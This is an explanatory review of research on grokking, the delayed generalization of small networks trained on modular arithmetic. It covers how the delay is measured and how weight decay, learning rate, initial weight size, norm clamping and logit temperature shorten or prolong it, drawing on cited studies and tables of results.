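# Methods for accelerating, inducing or suppressing grokking

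## What is the grokking delay, and how is a speed-up measured?

Grokking is the delayed generalization of a neural network that has already fitted its training data. Early in training, the network gets every training example right but does barely better than chance on held-out examples. Its accuracy on held-out examples barely improves for thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and then climbs, often to nearly 100%. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) call these three phases memorization, plateau and generalization. The length of the plateau depends heavily on how the network is trained, and researchers have found ways to shorten, eliminate, create and prolong it.

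*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect. A small two-layer transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps, but took close to 1,000,000 to fill in the other half correctly. The researchers turned off weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for that run to show how late generalization can begin. Using less training data also lengthened the delay. On a related task, with 25–30% of the table used for training, each percentage point removed added 40–50% to the median time to generalize.

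### The standard run

Modular addition has become the usual test task. The answer is the remainder after adding two numbers and dividing by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. The inputs run from 0 to 96, so the full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The experimenter picks 30% of them at random for training, about 2,800, and tests the network on the remaining 6,600 or so. Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 60 comes after 59. A network that can only guess on unseen pairs scores about 1%, because there are 97 possible answers.

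The network is a one-layer transformer. It first looks up each input symbol in a table of learned vectors, the embedding. An attention layer then moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block processes the result. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), the sequence is a, b and an equals sign, and each vector has 128 entries. At the equals sign, the network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer.

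The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

q_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q over the training pairs, where q is the probability the network gives the correct answer. An even guess over 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.99 on the correct answer gives about 0.01. Once the network ranks the correct answer first for every training pair, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits, which doesn't change its answers. This leads to softmax saturation, in which the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the weights) nearly vanishes.

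An optimizer is the rule that changes the weights at each step. Adam, on which AdamW builds, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step takes 0.1% off every weight. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed keeping the shrinkage apart from the gradient step. The common practice had been to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by √v as well, so weights with a history of large gradients shrank less than the others.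 In AdamW the shrinkage continues at full strength when the network has fitted its data and little gradient is left.

Howe uses all the training pairs at every step, so one step is one epoch, a full pass through the training data. His baseline networks fitted the training pairs within a few hundred epochs. All ten runs later generalized, the fastest after 5,500 epochs and the median after 19,950. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, but its set-up is established. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used it with p = 113, and the networks generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs.

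Nanda and colleagues also worked out what the network computes once it generalizes. It represents the input numbers a and b by Fourier features, the sines and cosines of wa and wb, with a frequency w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. This places the numbers on a circle, where addition is rotation. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the features using the trigonometric identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The logit for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms cos(w(a+b−c)), each of which peaks when c is correct. With a single frequency, neighbouring answers would score almost as high, but the terms for several frequencies reinforce one another only at the correct answer. The network they studied used five frequencies. Deleting those five reduced its performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The circuit grew gradually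 during the plateau, before test accuracy rose.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention learn about p/2 frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, describes how a transformer uses logarithms to reduce modular multiplication to addition.

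### Three meanings of "suppressing grokking"

Suppressing grokking can mean any of three things. The first is removing the delay, so that training and test accuracy rise together. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports eliminating grokking in this sense on algorithmic data, and inducing a delay on image, language and molecule data. The second is shortening the delay, so that test accuracy still plateaus but rises sooner. The third is preventing late generalization, which leaves the network in its memorizing state. The first and third both remove the late jump in test accuracy from the plot, but only the first produces a network that generalizes.

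In the grokking literature, "never" generalizing means not generalizing within the training budget, so a method that seems to prevent generalization may only postpone it. Nanda and colleagues, whose main runs lasted 40,000 epochs, saw no grokking without regularization (weight decay and similar constraints). The original division run also had no weight decay, but it generalized near step 1,000,000. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in task, network and share of data.

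Whether a method removes the grokking delay or only shortens it also depends partly on convention. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) sets the delay to zero whenever test accuracy reaches its threshold no later than training accuracy does, and counts a run as immediate generalization only if its delay is zero. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) instead counts any run that generalizes before a cutoff step as "early generalization". It chose the cutoff after seeing the results, placing it in a visible gap between two groups of runs.

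### Fitting time, generalization time, delay and speed-up

The fitting time is the first epoch at which training accuracy passes a threshold, usually 99%. The generalization time is the first epoch at which test accuracy passes its own threshold, for example 95%. The grokking delay is the generalization time minus the fitting time. The speed-up of an intervention is the baseline's generalization time divided by the generalization time under the intervention, so a speed-up of 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

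Speed-up is calculated from the generalization time because the delay can shrink just because a network fits its training data later. If two networks both generalize at epoch 20,000, one that fits at epoch 12,000 has a delay of 8,000 epochs and one that fits at epoch 300 has a delay of 19,700, but neither generalizes sooner. Fitting can happen this late in practice, since one extra loss term that Howe tried pushed it back to between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs.

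The thresholds differ between studies. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, require 99% accuracy on both training and test data. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses 80%, because its test offers two choices and random guessing would score 50%. It usefully writes the delay as a function of the threshold, but it saves the network only every 100 steps, so it can't time a crossing more precisely than that.

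The measured speed-up can also depend on how runs are averaged. At the strongest setting of another of Howe's extra losses, the median generalization time was 24,400 epochs, later than the baseline's 19,950. But when he compared each run with the baseline run that shared its random seed, the median run was 1.25 times faster. Both are fair summaries of the same ten runs, some of which sped up a great deal while two never generalized.

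### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose someone trains four networks and notes their test accuracy every 1,000 steps. The numbers in this log are invented.

| Step | Method A | Method B | AdamW, decay 1 | AdamW, decay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 70% | 2% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 97% | 96% | 3% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
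| 6,000 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 99% |
| 7,000 | 99% | 99% | 60% | 99% |
| 8,000 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Seconds per 1,000 steps | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Which method is faster can depend on whether the delay is measured to the first crossing of the accuracy threshold or to the stable crossing, after which accuracy stays above the threshold for the rest of training. If method A first crosses 95% at step 2,000 but falls back twice and stays above only from step 6,000, while method B crosses at step 4,000 and stays above, then A is faster by first crossing but slower by stable crossing. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, measured a reversal of this kind between versions of the optimizer Muon. A common compromise is to require three evaluations in a row above the threshold. Howe uses this rule, as does *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026),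 which adopts it because accuracy can swing rapidly across the threshold at high learning rates.

Measuring wall-clock time reverses the ranking again. B's steps take twice as long as A's, so B needs 80 seconds to reach its stable crossing and A needs 60. Howe's extra loss makes each epoch take about 1.5 times as long, so it must cut the number of epochs by more than a third to save any time.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Method B has a speed-up of 2 against AdamW with a weight decay of 1, but only 0.75 against AdamW with a weight decay of 2, so raising the weight decay would work better than switching to B. Weight decay can have a similar effect in real runs. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, doubling it from 1 to 2 cut the mean generalization time from 3,398 steps to 1,528, a speed-up of 2.2 without any new method. When a paper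 claims a large speed-up, the first thing to check is therefore how well the baseline was tuned. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024), for example, claims a speed-up of more than 50, but its baseline is in dispute.

Baselines also do not transfer between papers. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a one-layer baseline very close to that of Nanda and colleagues. The most visible difference was their learning rate of 0.0006 instead of 0.001. Only 8 of their 25 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs.

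### Runs that never generalize

The other 17 runs are censored, meaning that they had not generalized when the budget ran out and nobody knows when, or whether, they would have. The mean generalization time of the 8 successful runs is 37,350 epochs. Counting each of the 17 failures as the full budget of 50,000 epochs and averaging over all 25 runs gives the restricted mean, 45,952 epochs. This mean includes the failed runs, but it depends on the budget and can only understate the true mean.

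Leaving out the failed baseline runs understates the speed-up in this experiment. With the full package of changes that Hampton and colleagues tested, all 25 runs generalized, at a mean of 768 epochs. That is a speed-up of 49 over the successful baseline runs and of 60 over the baseline's restricted mean, which includes the failures. When the intervention's own runs fail, leaving them out overstates the speed-up. For example, suppose 2 of a method's 10 runs generalize at epoch 5,000 and the rest never do, while the baseline always generalizes at epoch 20,000. The method has a speed-up of 4 if only successful runs count. If the failures are scored at 50,000 epochs, its mean is 41,000, and it is about half as fast as the baseline.

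*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) excludes failed runs from its mean delays but reports how many there were, which is adequate if readers look at both figures. Howe counts unfinished runs as finishing at the budget when comparing them with their baselines, and also plots survival curves, which show the fraction of runs that have not yet generalized at each epoch. These curves don't require assigning finishing times to unfinished runs. If there is no room for a curve, readers need at least the number of successes, the budget and a restricted mean to compare two methods.

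A run that generalizes and then relapses is harder to score. Hampton and colleagues trained two-layer networks for the full 50,000 epochs, and all 50 runs crossed 95% at some point. Afterwards, 22 of the 25 baseline runs fell below 95% at least once, compared with 7 of the 25 runs with the intervention. At the final epoch, however, 23 baseline runs were above 95%, compared with 20 intervention runs. That difference is small, and they chose this analysis after seeing the pattern. They could see the pattern only because they kept training. Howe stops a run 3,000 epochs after its test accuracy settles at 99%, so his figures would not show a later collapse.

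### Where one can intervene

There are six places in the standard run where a method can act on the delay, and a single method may use several of them. Hampton and colleagues change the hidden representations, the outputs, the starting embedding and the weight decay together, so it is hard to attribute the gain to any one change.

| Place | Example of an intervention | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weight decay; a norm clamp, which rescales the weights to keep their overall size fixed | Liu and colleagues; Howe |
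| Outputs | Changing the scale of the logits | Hampton and colleagues |
| Hidden representations | Forcing hidden vectors to unit length; an extra loss that groups them by answer | Hampton and colleagues; Howe |
| Gradients | Amplifying the slowly varying part; giving every direction of the update equal strength | Lee and colleagues; Wang |
| Starting point | Putting Fourier features into the embedding before training | Hampton and colleagues |
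| Data | Training on a larger share of the table | Power and colleagues |

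## How much do weight decay, learning rate and initial weight size change the delay?

Every training run needs a weight decay, a learning rate and a size for its initial weights, so these are the easiest settings to adjust. They can also change the delay greatly. In one set of runs described below, lowering the learning rate twentyfold made generalization take about 120 times as long.

### Weight decay as a clock

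Once a network fits its training pairs with near certainty, the training gradient has nearly vanished. If AdamW's gradient step vanishes too, only the shrinking by ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, remains. After t steps, a weight that started at w₀ then has the value

w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) · w₀

The weight therefore halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 693 steps with a weight decay of 1 and about 6,930 with a weight decay of 0.1. Only the product of the two settings matters, so lowering the learning rate tenfold slows the shrinkage as much as lowering the weight decay tenfold.

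This calculation ignores the gradient and doesn't give the number of halvings needed for generalization. Uniform shrinking alone cannot make a network generalize. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, scaling every weight down by the same factor makes the logits smaller but keeps their order, so the answers don't change. For the answers to change, some weights must shrink more than others, and the gradient causes this difference. As the logits shrink, the training loss rises, and the gradient builds back up the weights that produce the training answers. Weights that contribute nothing to those answers keep shrinking.

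Adam's steps don't necessarily become tiny when the gradients do, because Adam divides the average gradient m by √v. If all gradients become 1,000 times smaller and stay that way, m and √v eventually shrink by the same factor and the step is as large as before, unless the gradients are so small that the constant ε dominates.

### A provable case: ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, ICML 2026) proves that the delay occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The model predicts with a weighted sum of m fixed features and has more features than its n training examples. It starts from random weights with variance ν² and learns by plain gradient descent. The correct answers are the noiseless outputs of a "teacher", a model of the same form with weights θ*.

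A toy model with two weights shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the teacher's weights are 1 and 0, and the only training example has features (1, 0), so its target output is 1. The loss gradient moves the first weight to about 1 but doesn't change the second. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, this takes about 50 steps. If the second weight started at 3, the model then outputs nearly 4 for a test input with features (1, 1), where the teacher's output is 1. Only weight decay can correct this error, and it takes about 3,400 steps to bring the second weight below 0.1.

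With many features, the same thing happens in every direction that the training examples leave unconstrained. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c. The paper proves that, with high probability,

t₁ ≤ n · ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ησ)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ)

Here b is an upper limit on the length of a feature vector, θ₀ is the vector of initial weights, and Φ is the table of training features. σ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Both measure how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. The proof requires enough examples, more features than examples, and a small enough weight decay and learning rate.

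Weight decay appears only in the bound on generalization time, so a smaller decay delays generalization without delaying fitting. With 100 examples, 1,000 normally distributed features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ν² = 1 and both error thresholds at 0.01, a sharper version of the bounds gives at most about 1,500 steps for fitting and at least 12,000 for generalization. Dividing the decay by ten raises the minimum for generalization to 120,000 steps.

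The measured times followed these curves closely when the researchers varied the weight decay, the number of examples, the number of features and the initial variance. Two-layer neural networks behaved similarly. But the teacher's outputs in the regression runs were so small that a model that always output 0 would have had a test error of about 0.001, well under the threshold. In the runs that trained both layers of a neural network, the correct answer was always 0. These experiments measure how long it takes for the starting weights to stop affecting the model's outputs. A network that learns modular addition also has to build Fourier features, and ridge regression cannot represent that step because its features are fixed.

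### The norm-separation law

In a preprint, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, carried the clock over to transformers. They assume that a network can fit its training data either by memorizing, which takes a large weight norm, or with Fourier features, which take a small one. After the network has memorized, weight decay moves it from the first kind of solution to the second. Because the shrinking is exponential, the time this takes depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the norms. Up to a constant factor,

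delay = (1/γ) · ln(‖θ_fit‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²)

where θ_fit stands for the weights at fitting time, θ_gen for the weights after generalization, and γ for the rate of shrinking per step. The paper sets γ to ηλ for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and to at least ηλ for AdamW. The derivation also assumes that the training gradient is zero once the network fits the data, and that the network's outputs then depend almost linearly on its weights. By the paper's own estimate, the linearity argument calls for a width well above 2,000, whereas the networks in the experiments have a width of 128. The researchers rely instead on how closely the measured norms follow an exponential curve.

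Most of the paper's 293 runs trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with half the addition table as training data. In ten runs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the network generalized after 1,840 steps on average, about 1,000 steps after fitting the training data. The squared norm of the weights fell exponentially from about 3,700 to about 300, at a rate of 0.0014 per step. The paper compares this rate with the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ = 0.001, and concludes that AdamW amplifies the decay by about 41%. However, weight decay alone would shrink the weights at the rate ηλ and their squares at twice that rate, 0.002. The squared norm therefore fell more slowly than under decay alone, presumably because gradient updates kept increasing some of the weights.

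With the measured rate and norms, the formula predicts a delay of about 1,250 steps for these ten runs, which is 25% too long. Over 60 runs with the same settings, its average error was 35%, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. Always guessing the mean delay would have been more accurate, because the standard deviation of the delays was only about 19% of the mean.

Changing the task is a harder test of the law. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. For multiplication modulo 97, the reported rate and norms imply a delay of about 2,050 steps, but the measured delay was 3,320. In both cases the law gets the direction right but not the size. It did better on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of three hidden bits are 1. The norm was larger at the end of training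 than at fitting time, so the law predicted no delay, and none of the 15 runs showed one.

The learning rate had a much stronger effect than the clock allows:

| Learning rate | Mean generalization time (steps) | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 4 of 5 |

If the time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the last row would be around 17,000 steps. The gap may arise because a low learning rate slows both the shrinking of the old weights and the gradient steps that build the new features.

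### How much decay is too little or too much?

Truong and colleagues also varied the weight decay, with ten runs per setting. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* did the same on addition modulo 97, with three runs per setting. It used a wider transformer (512 instead of 128), trained on only 20% of the table, and used the whole training set at every step. Both studies used AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. The second study reports delays instead of generalization times, but the two differ little because its networks fit the training set within a few thousand steps.

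| Weight decay | Narrow transformer: generalized | Mean generalization time | Wide transformer: generalized | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Judging by the published averages, the narrow transformer's delay fell roughly in inverse proportion to weight decay, from about 12,100 steps at a decay of 0.1 to 1,000 at 1. The logarithm in the norm-separation law stayed close to 2 throughout this range, and correcting for it makes the results at the different decay settings agree less well.

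The failures at a weight decay of 0.01 may only mean that training was too short. At that setting, decay alone takes about 69,000 steps to halve a weight, but the narrow networks trained for only 15,000. The wide networks trained for 400,000 steps, but would have needed about two million if their delay scaled inversely with weight decay.

Too much weight decay interferes with fitting. At a decay of 2, the narrow network's squared norm was only about 600 when it fitted the data, compared with 2,600 at a decay of 1, and most runs never generalized. The wide transformer tolerated a decay of 5, but the data show no clear benefit from raising decay above 0.5. The study calls 5 the optimum, which is doubtful because the mean delay in five repeat runs was 50,800 steps, the same as in five runs at a decay of 1. It is also unclear why the wide network tolerated so much more decay than the narrow one,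 because they differ in share of data and batch size as well as width.

The systematic study found a much sharper limit in a four-layer feed-forward network trained by SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the mean delay from 220,000 steps to 25,333, close to the tenfold reduction that the clock implies. But at 0.002, only twice that decay, no run fit even the training data within 60,000 steps. Applying weight decay only after the network has fit the training data might avoid this.

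Workable values are much lower for SGD than for AdamW because SGD does not rescale the gradient, so weight decay competes with the raw gradient, which may be small. This also explains why plain SGD failed in all five of Truong and colleagues' SGD runs, which used AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. The weights shrank almost to zero before the network had learned anything. Those runs show that AdamW's settings don't suit SGD, but they did not test SGD with settings chosen for it.

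The effect of weight decay can also be mistaken for an effect of architecture. In the systematic study, two-layer networks generalized in four of five runs at a decay of 0.002, while four-layer networks failed in all five. Four-layer networks succeeded in all five runs at a decay of 0.0005, with twice the width and three times the learning rate, so depth alone did not cause the failures. The ranking of activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer, also reversed between the two decay settings. At the stronger decay, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, succeeded in two of five runs, and GELU, a smooth relative of it, in none. At the weaker decay, both succeeded in every run, but GELU had a mean delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 196,800 for ReLU.

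The study also recorded the root-mean-square size of the weights when each network generalized, with one run per configuration. It was near 0.022 in each of five networks of width 512, and the researchers propose that generalization becomes possible below a characteristic norm. Even if they are right, the time the weights take to shrink to that norm explains little of the delay. At the same learning rate and weight decay, a GELU network and a ReLU network generalized at almost the same norm, but with delays of 54,000 and 180,000 steps. In the transformer with a weight decay of 1, the weights had shrunk to a fifth of their initial size by the end of the plateau. Decay alone could have shrunk them that much in 1,600 steps, but the delay was 58,000 steps.

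### Other penalties on the weights

Weight decay favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, takes the same fixed amount off every weight at each step. A weight of 0.5 that loses 0.001 per step reaches zero after 500 steps, whereas weight decay would only bring it closer to zero. The L1 penalty therefore favours solutions with few nonzero weights. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions. Penalizing it removes the weaker directions, which favours low-rank matrices.

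*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Tikeng Notsawo et al., 2025) extends the theory of grokking to such penalties. In Xu, Vardi and Safran's summary, training first minimizes the loss, and then the penalty dominates on a time scale proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is now the strength of whichever penalty is used. This time scale is therefore not specific to weight decay. Which penalty helps should depend on the task, since favoring sparse weights is useful only if some sparse solution generalizes.

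Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, doesn't shrink the weights directly, so it doesn't set a comparable timescale for the delay. It doesn't reliably remove the delay either. Gromov found in 2023 that grokking occurs with dropout, with weight decay and with no regularization, as Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Let Me Grok for You*.

### Smaller initial weights

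Smaller initial weights shorten the delay because weight decay has less to remove. In the ridge-regression bound, the initial variance appears inside the logarithm, so halving every initial weight cuts the delay by the time weight decay takes to halve the weights. With the settings above, this is about 6,900 of the 12,000 steps.

Small initial weights may have a second benefit in neural networks. A network with large initial weights can fit its training data while barely changing its internal features, which researchers call lazy training. If the initial weights are small, the network has to reshape its features to produce the right outputs, and on modular addition these new features generalize. Several groups, including Liu and colleagues, found that networks generalize sooner when the initial weights are smaller than the default. Large initial weights can create a delay where there was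 none.

Lazy training does not seem to be the whole cause of the delay, because a well-chosen initial size does not always remove it. Xu, Ni and colleagues trained a three-layer feed-forward network on a quarter of the table for addition modulo 113. They searched 15 multiples of the default initial size, from 0.1 to 1.5, together with five learning rates and seven decay values, and kept the combination that reached 90% test accuracy first. For inputs that carry no information about the numbers' order, the best combination was 0.2 times the default initial size, a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 5. The network still generalized much later than it fitted its training data. When the inputs were Fourier features, the same kind of network, tuned in the same way, fitted and generalized together.

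Small initial weights helped, since the best setting in the search used a fifth of the default size and an even smaller size did worse, but they didn't supply the features the network was missing. The search looked for the earliest generalization, not the shortest delay, so another setting might shorten the delay, but probably only by making the network fit the training data more slowly.

### Raising the effective learning rate again

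Shrinking the weights also makes later updates have a larger effect. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale hidden vectors to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one. To account for this, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025, a Google DeepMind preprint) uses an effective learning rate, which divides the learning rate η by the weight norm ‖θ‖ for optimizers such as Adam and by ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent. Halving the norm therefore doubles the effective learning rate for optimizers such as Adam and quadruples it for plain gradient descent.

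On this view, weight decay speeds up generalization partly because it raises the effective learning rate, which can also be raised without shrinking the weights. The researchers' method, re-warming, places a normalization layer before each nonlinearity and scales each weight matrix back to its initial norm after every step. With the norm fixed, the effective learning rate depends only on the learning-rate schedule, which re-warming resets to a high value from time to time. The resets can follow a fixed cycle, or a statistical test can trigger one when the sum of deviations in the loss passes a limit.

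Lyle and colleagues tested the method on addition modulo 117, training one-block transformers on 20% of the addition table for up to one million steps. Nearly all the networks fitted the training data within about 1,000 steps. They report that re-warming the learning rate could bring on generalization at any point in training. The learning rates that worked also changed the hidden features fastest, as measured by which neurons responded to which examples and how similar the hidden vectors of different examples were. Because the weight norm stayed the same, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that delayed generalization requires the norm to fall.

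They intend re-warming mainly for training on data that change over time. A network that has trained on early data often ends up performing worse on later data than a freshly initialized network would, an effect known as primacy bias. The features it learned first persist and interfere with later learning, much as memorizing features do during the grokking plateau. Re-warming improved generalization in image classification with a growing dataset and also helped in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and the correct outputs change during training. The increase has to be temporary because a high learning rate, while it lets the network discard old features, also prevents the small adjustments needed for good final performance.

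## What happens when the growth of weights and outputs is stopped?

Re-warming holds the weight norm fixed to control the effective learning rate. Liu and colleagues had already fixed the norm in 2022, to test how much its size determines whether a network generalizes. After each ordinary optimizer step, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor that restored the original norm. This kept the weights on a sphere whose radius was the chosen norm, so training could change only their direction.

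Liu and colleagues trained networks with the weight norm fixed at different values and plotted the final loss against the norm. The training loss formed an L, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss formed a U, with its lowest point at a middle norm. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data with weights that don't generalize. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 without this constraint, the norm rose into this region, peaked during the plateau and fell below its starting value when the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues started a network at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

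### A norm clamp and its delay law

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, used such a constraint to measure how generalization time depends on the norm. Their preprint comes from the group behind the norm-separation law. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network normally and record its weight norm N_c at the moment it generalizes. They call this the critical norm.
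2. Restart from the same initial weights with the same training pairs, and choose a ratio ρ.
3. From a fixed step after the network has fitted its training data, multiply every weight matrix by ρN_c/‖W‖ after each AdamW step, where ‖W‖ is the current norm. Leave Adam's running averages alone.

The clamp almost completely cancels weight decay. With the usual settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, and the rescaling reverses this. The only remaining effect is that the gradient step is about 0.1% larger relative to the weights. A weight that contributes nothing can then shrink only when the gradient enlarges other weights and the rescaling shrinks them all. The clamped networks still generalized, even though the weight-decay clock described in the previous section was no longer running.

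The main experiments used a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59, with 16 runs per setting. Generalization was defined as 90% test accuracy. The critical norm was about 54.6. The same test was repeated on a one-layer transformer.

| Held norm ρ | Feed-forward network: median generalization time (steps) | Transformer without LayerNorm: median generalization time (steps) |
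|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

Over most of this range, the generalization time T grew exponentially with the held norm:

T = C · e^(αρ)

C is a constant for the task and α measures the sensitivity to the norm. For the feed-forward network, α was about 7.5, so raising ρ from 1.0 to 1.2 multiplies the time by e^(7.5 × 0.2) = e^1.5, or about 4.5, from 4,077 steps to about 18,300. Separate fits for four moduli between 41 and 71 gave α from 7.1 to 7.9. The transformer's α was about 15, so the law predicts that the same 20% increase would slow it by a factor of about 22. The measured factor was 15, because the growth levelled off at the top of the range.

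The law suggests that the critical norm is not a threshold the network must reach. Clamped networks generalized at whatever norm they had, above or below the critical one. This is evidence against the proposal in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* that generalization becomes possible only below a characteristic norm. The critical norm looks like a threshold in free training because the norm at generalization varied by only 1–2% as the training share went from 30% to 65%. Most runs at ρ = 1.3 generalized when given 30,000 steps. None had done so within 20,000 steps, which the group had earlier taken to mean that generalization was prevented.

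The learning rate mattered much less than in free training. Raising it eightfold, from 0.001 to 0.008, cut the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the held norm. In the free runs of the previous section, a twentyfold change in learning rate changed the time by a factor of about 120. One reason may be that the learning rate no longer sets how fast the norm falls.

Truong and colleagues found that clamping the weight norm below the critical norm gave no speed-up that stronger weight decay could not. These clamped runs fell on the same curve of norm against time to generalization as runs trained without a clamp at decays from 1 to 8. Only the slow, high-norm runs lay off the curve. Rescaling the weights once and then training freely left the time to generalization within about 15% of the control, because the norm soon drifted back. Starting with small weights also made little difference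 in this network, for the same reason. The benefit of small initial weights found in other studies may therefore depend on settings that keep the weights small.

The law also has a lower limit. With modulus 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 fitted their training data but did not generalize within the budget, presumably because the norm was too small for the solution to form efficiently. The results on sparse parity differed in part. Clamping the norm high still slowed generalization, but weaker weight decay produced the same slow, high-norm runs.

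### The norm acts mostly through the logits

Scaling up all the weights also enlarges the logits. The feed-forward network has three weight matrices in a row (the embedding, the hidden layer and the output layer), so making each 1.15 times larger multiplies the logits by roughly 1.15³, or 1.5. A norm clamp therefore changes both the weight norm and the size of the logits, and the delay law doesn't separate their effects.

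In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the weight norm from the logit size with a temperature, a fixed number τ that divides the logits before the softmax. Because τ isn't a weight, it can shrink the logits without changing the norm. The table gives the results for addition modulo 59, with 12 runs per row. The logit size is the length of the logit vector after division by τ, averaged over all input pairs at the time of generalization.

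| Held norm ρ | Temperature τ | Logit size | Median generalization time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% delayed generalization by 8,925 steps. Using temperature to restore the original logit size at the higher norm removed 83% of that delay, and 89% in the same experiment modulo 97. The fitting time stayed between 175 and 200 steps throughout, so temperature did not speed up all learning. Even without an increase in the norm (ρ = 1), a temperature of 1.7 cut the generalization time from 3,675 steps to 1,700, a 2.2-fold speed-up.

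Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, logit size alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of generalization time, and the norm added only one or two percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because Truong measured the logits at the moment of generalization, and their size at that point may partly depend on how long training took.

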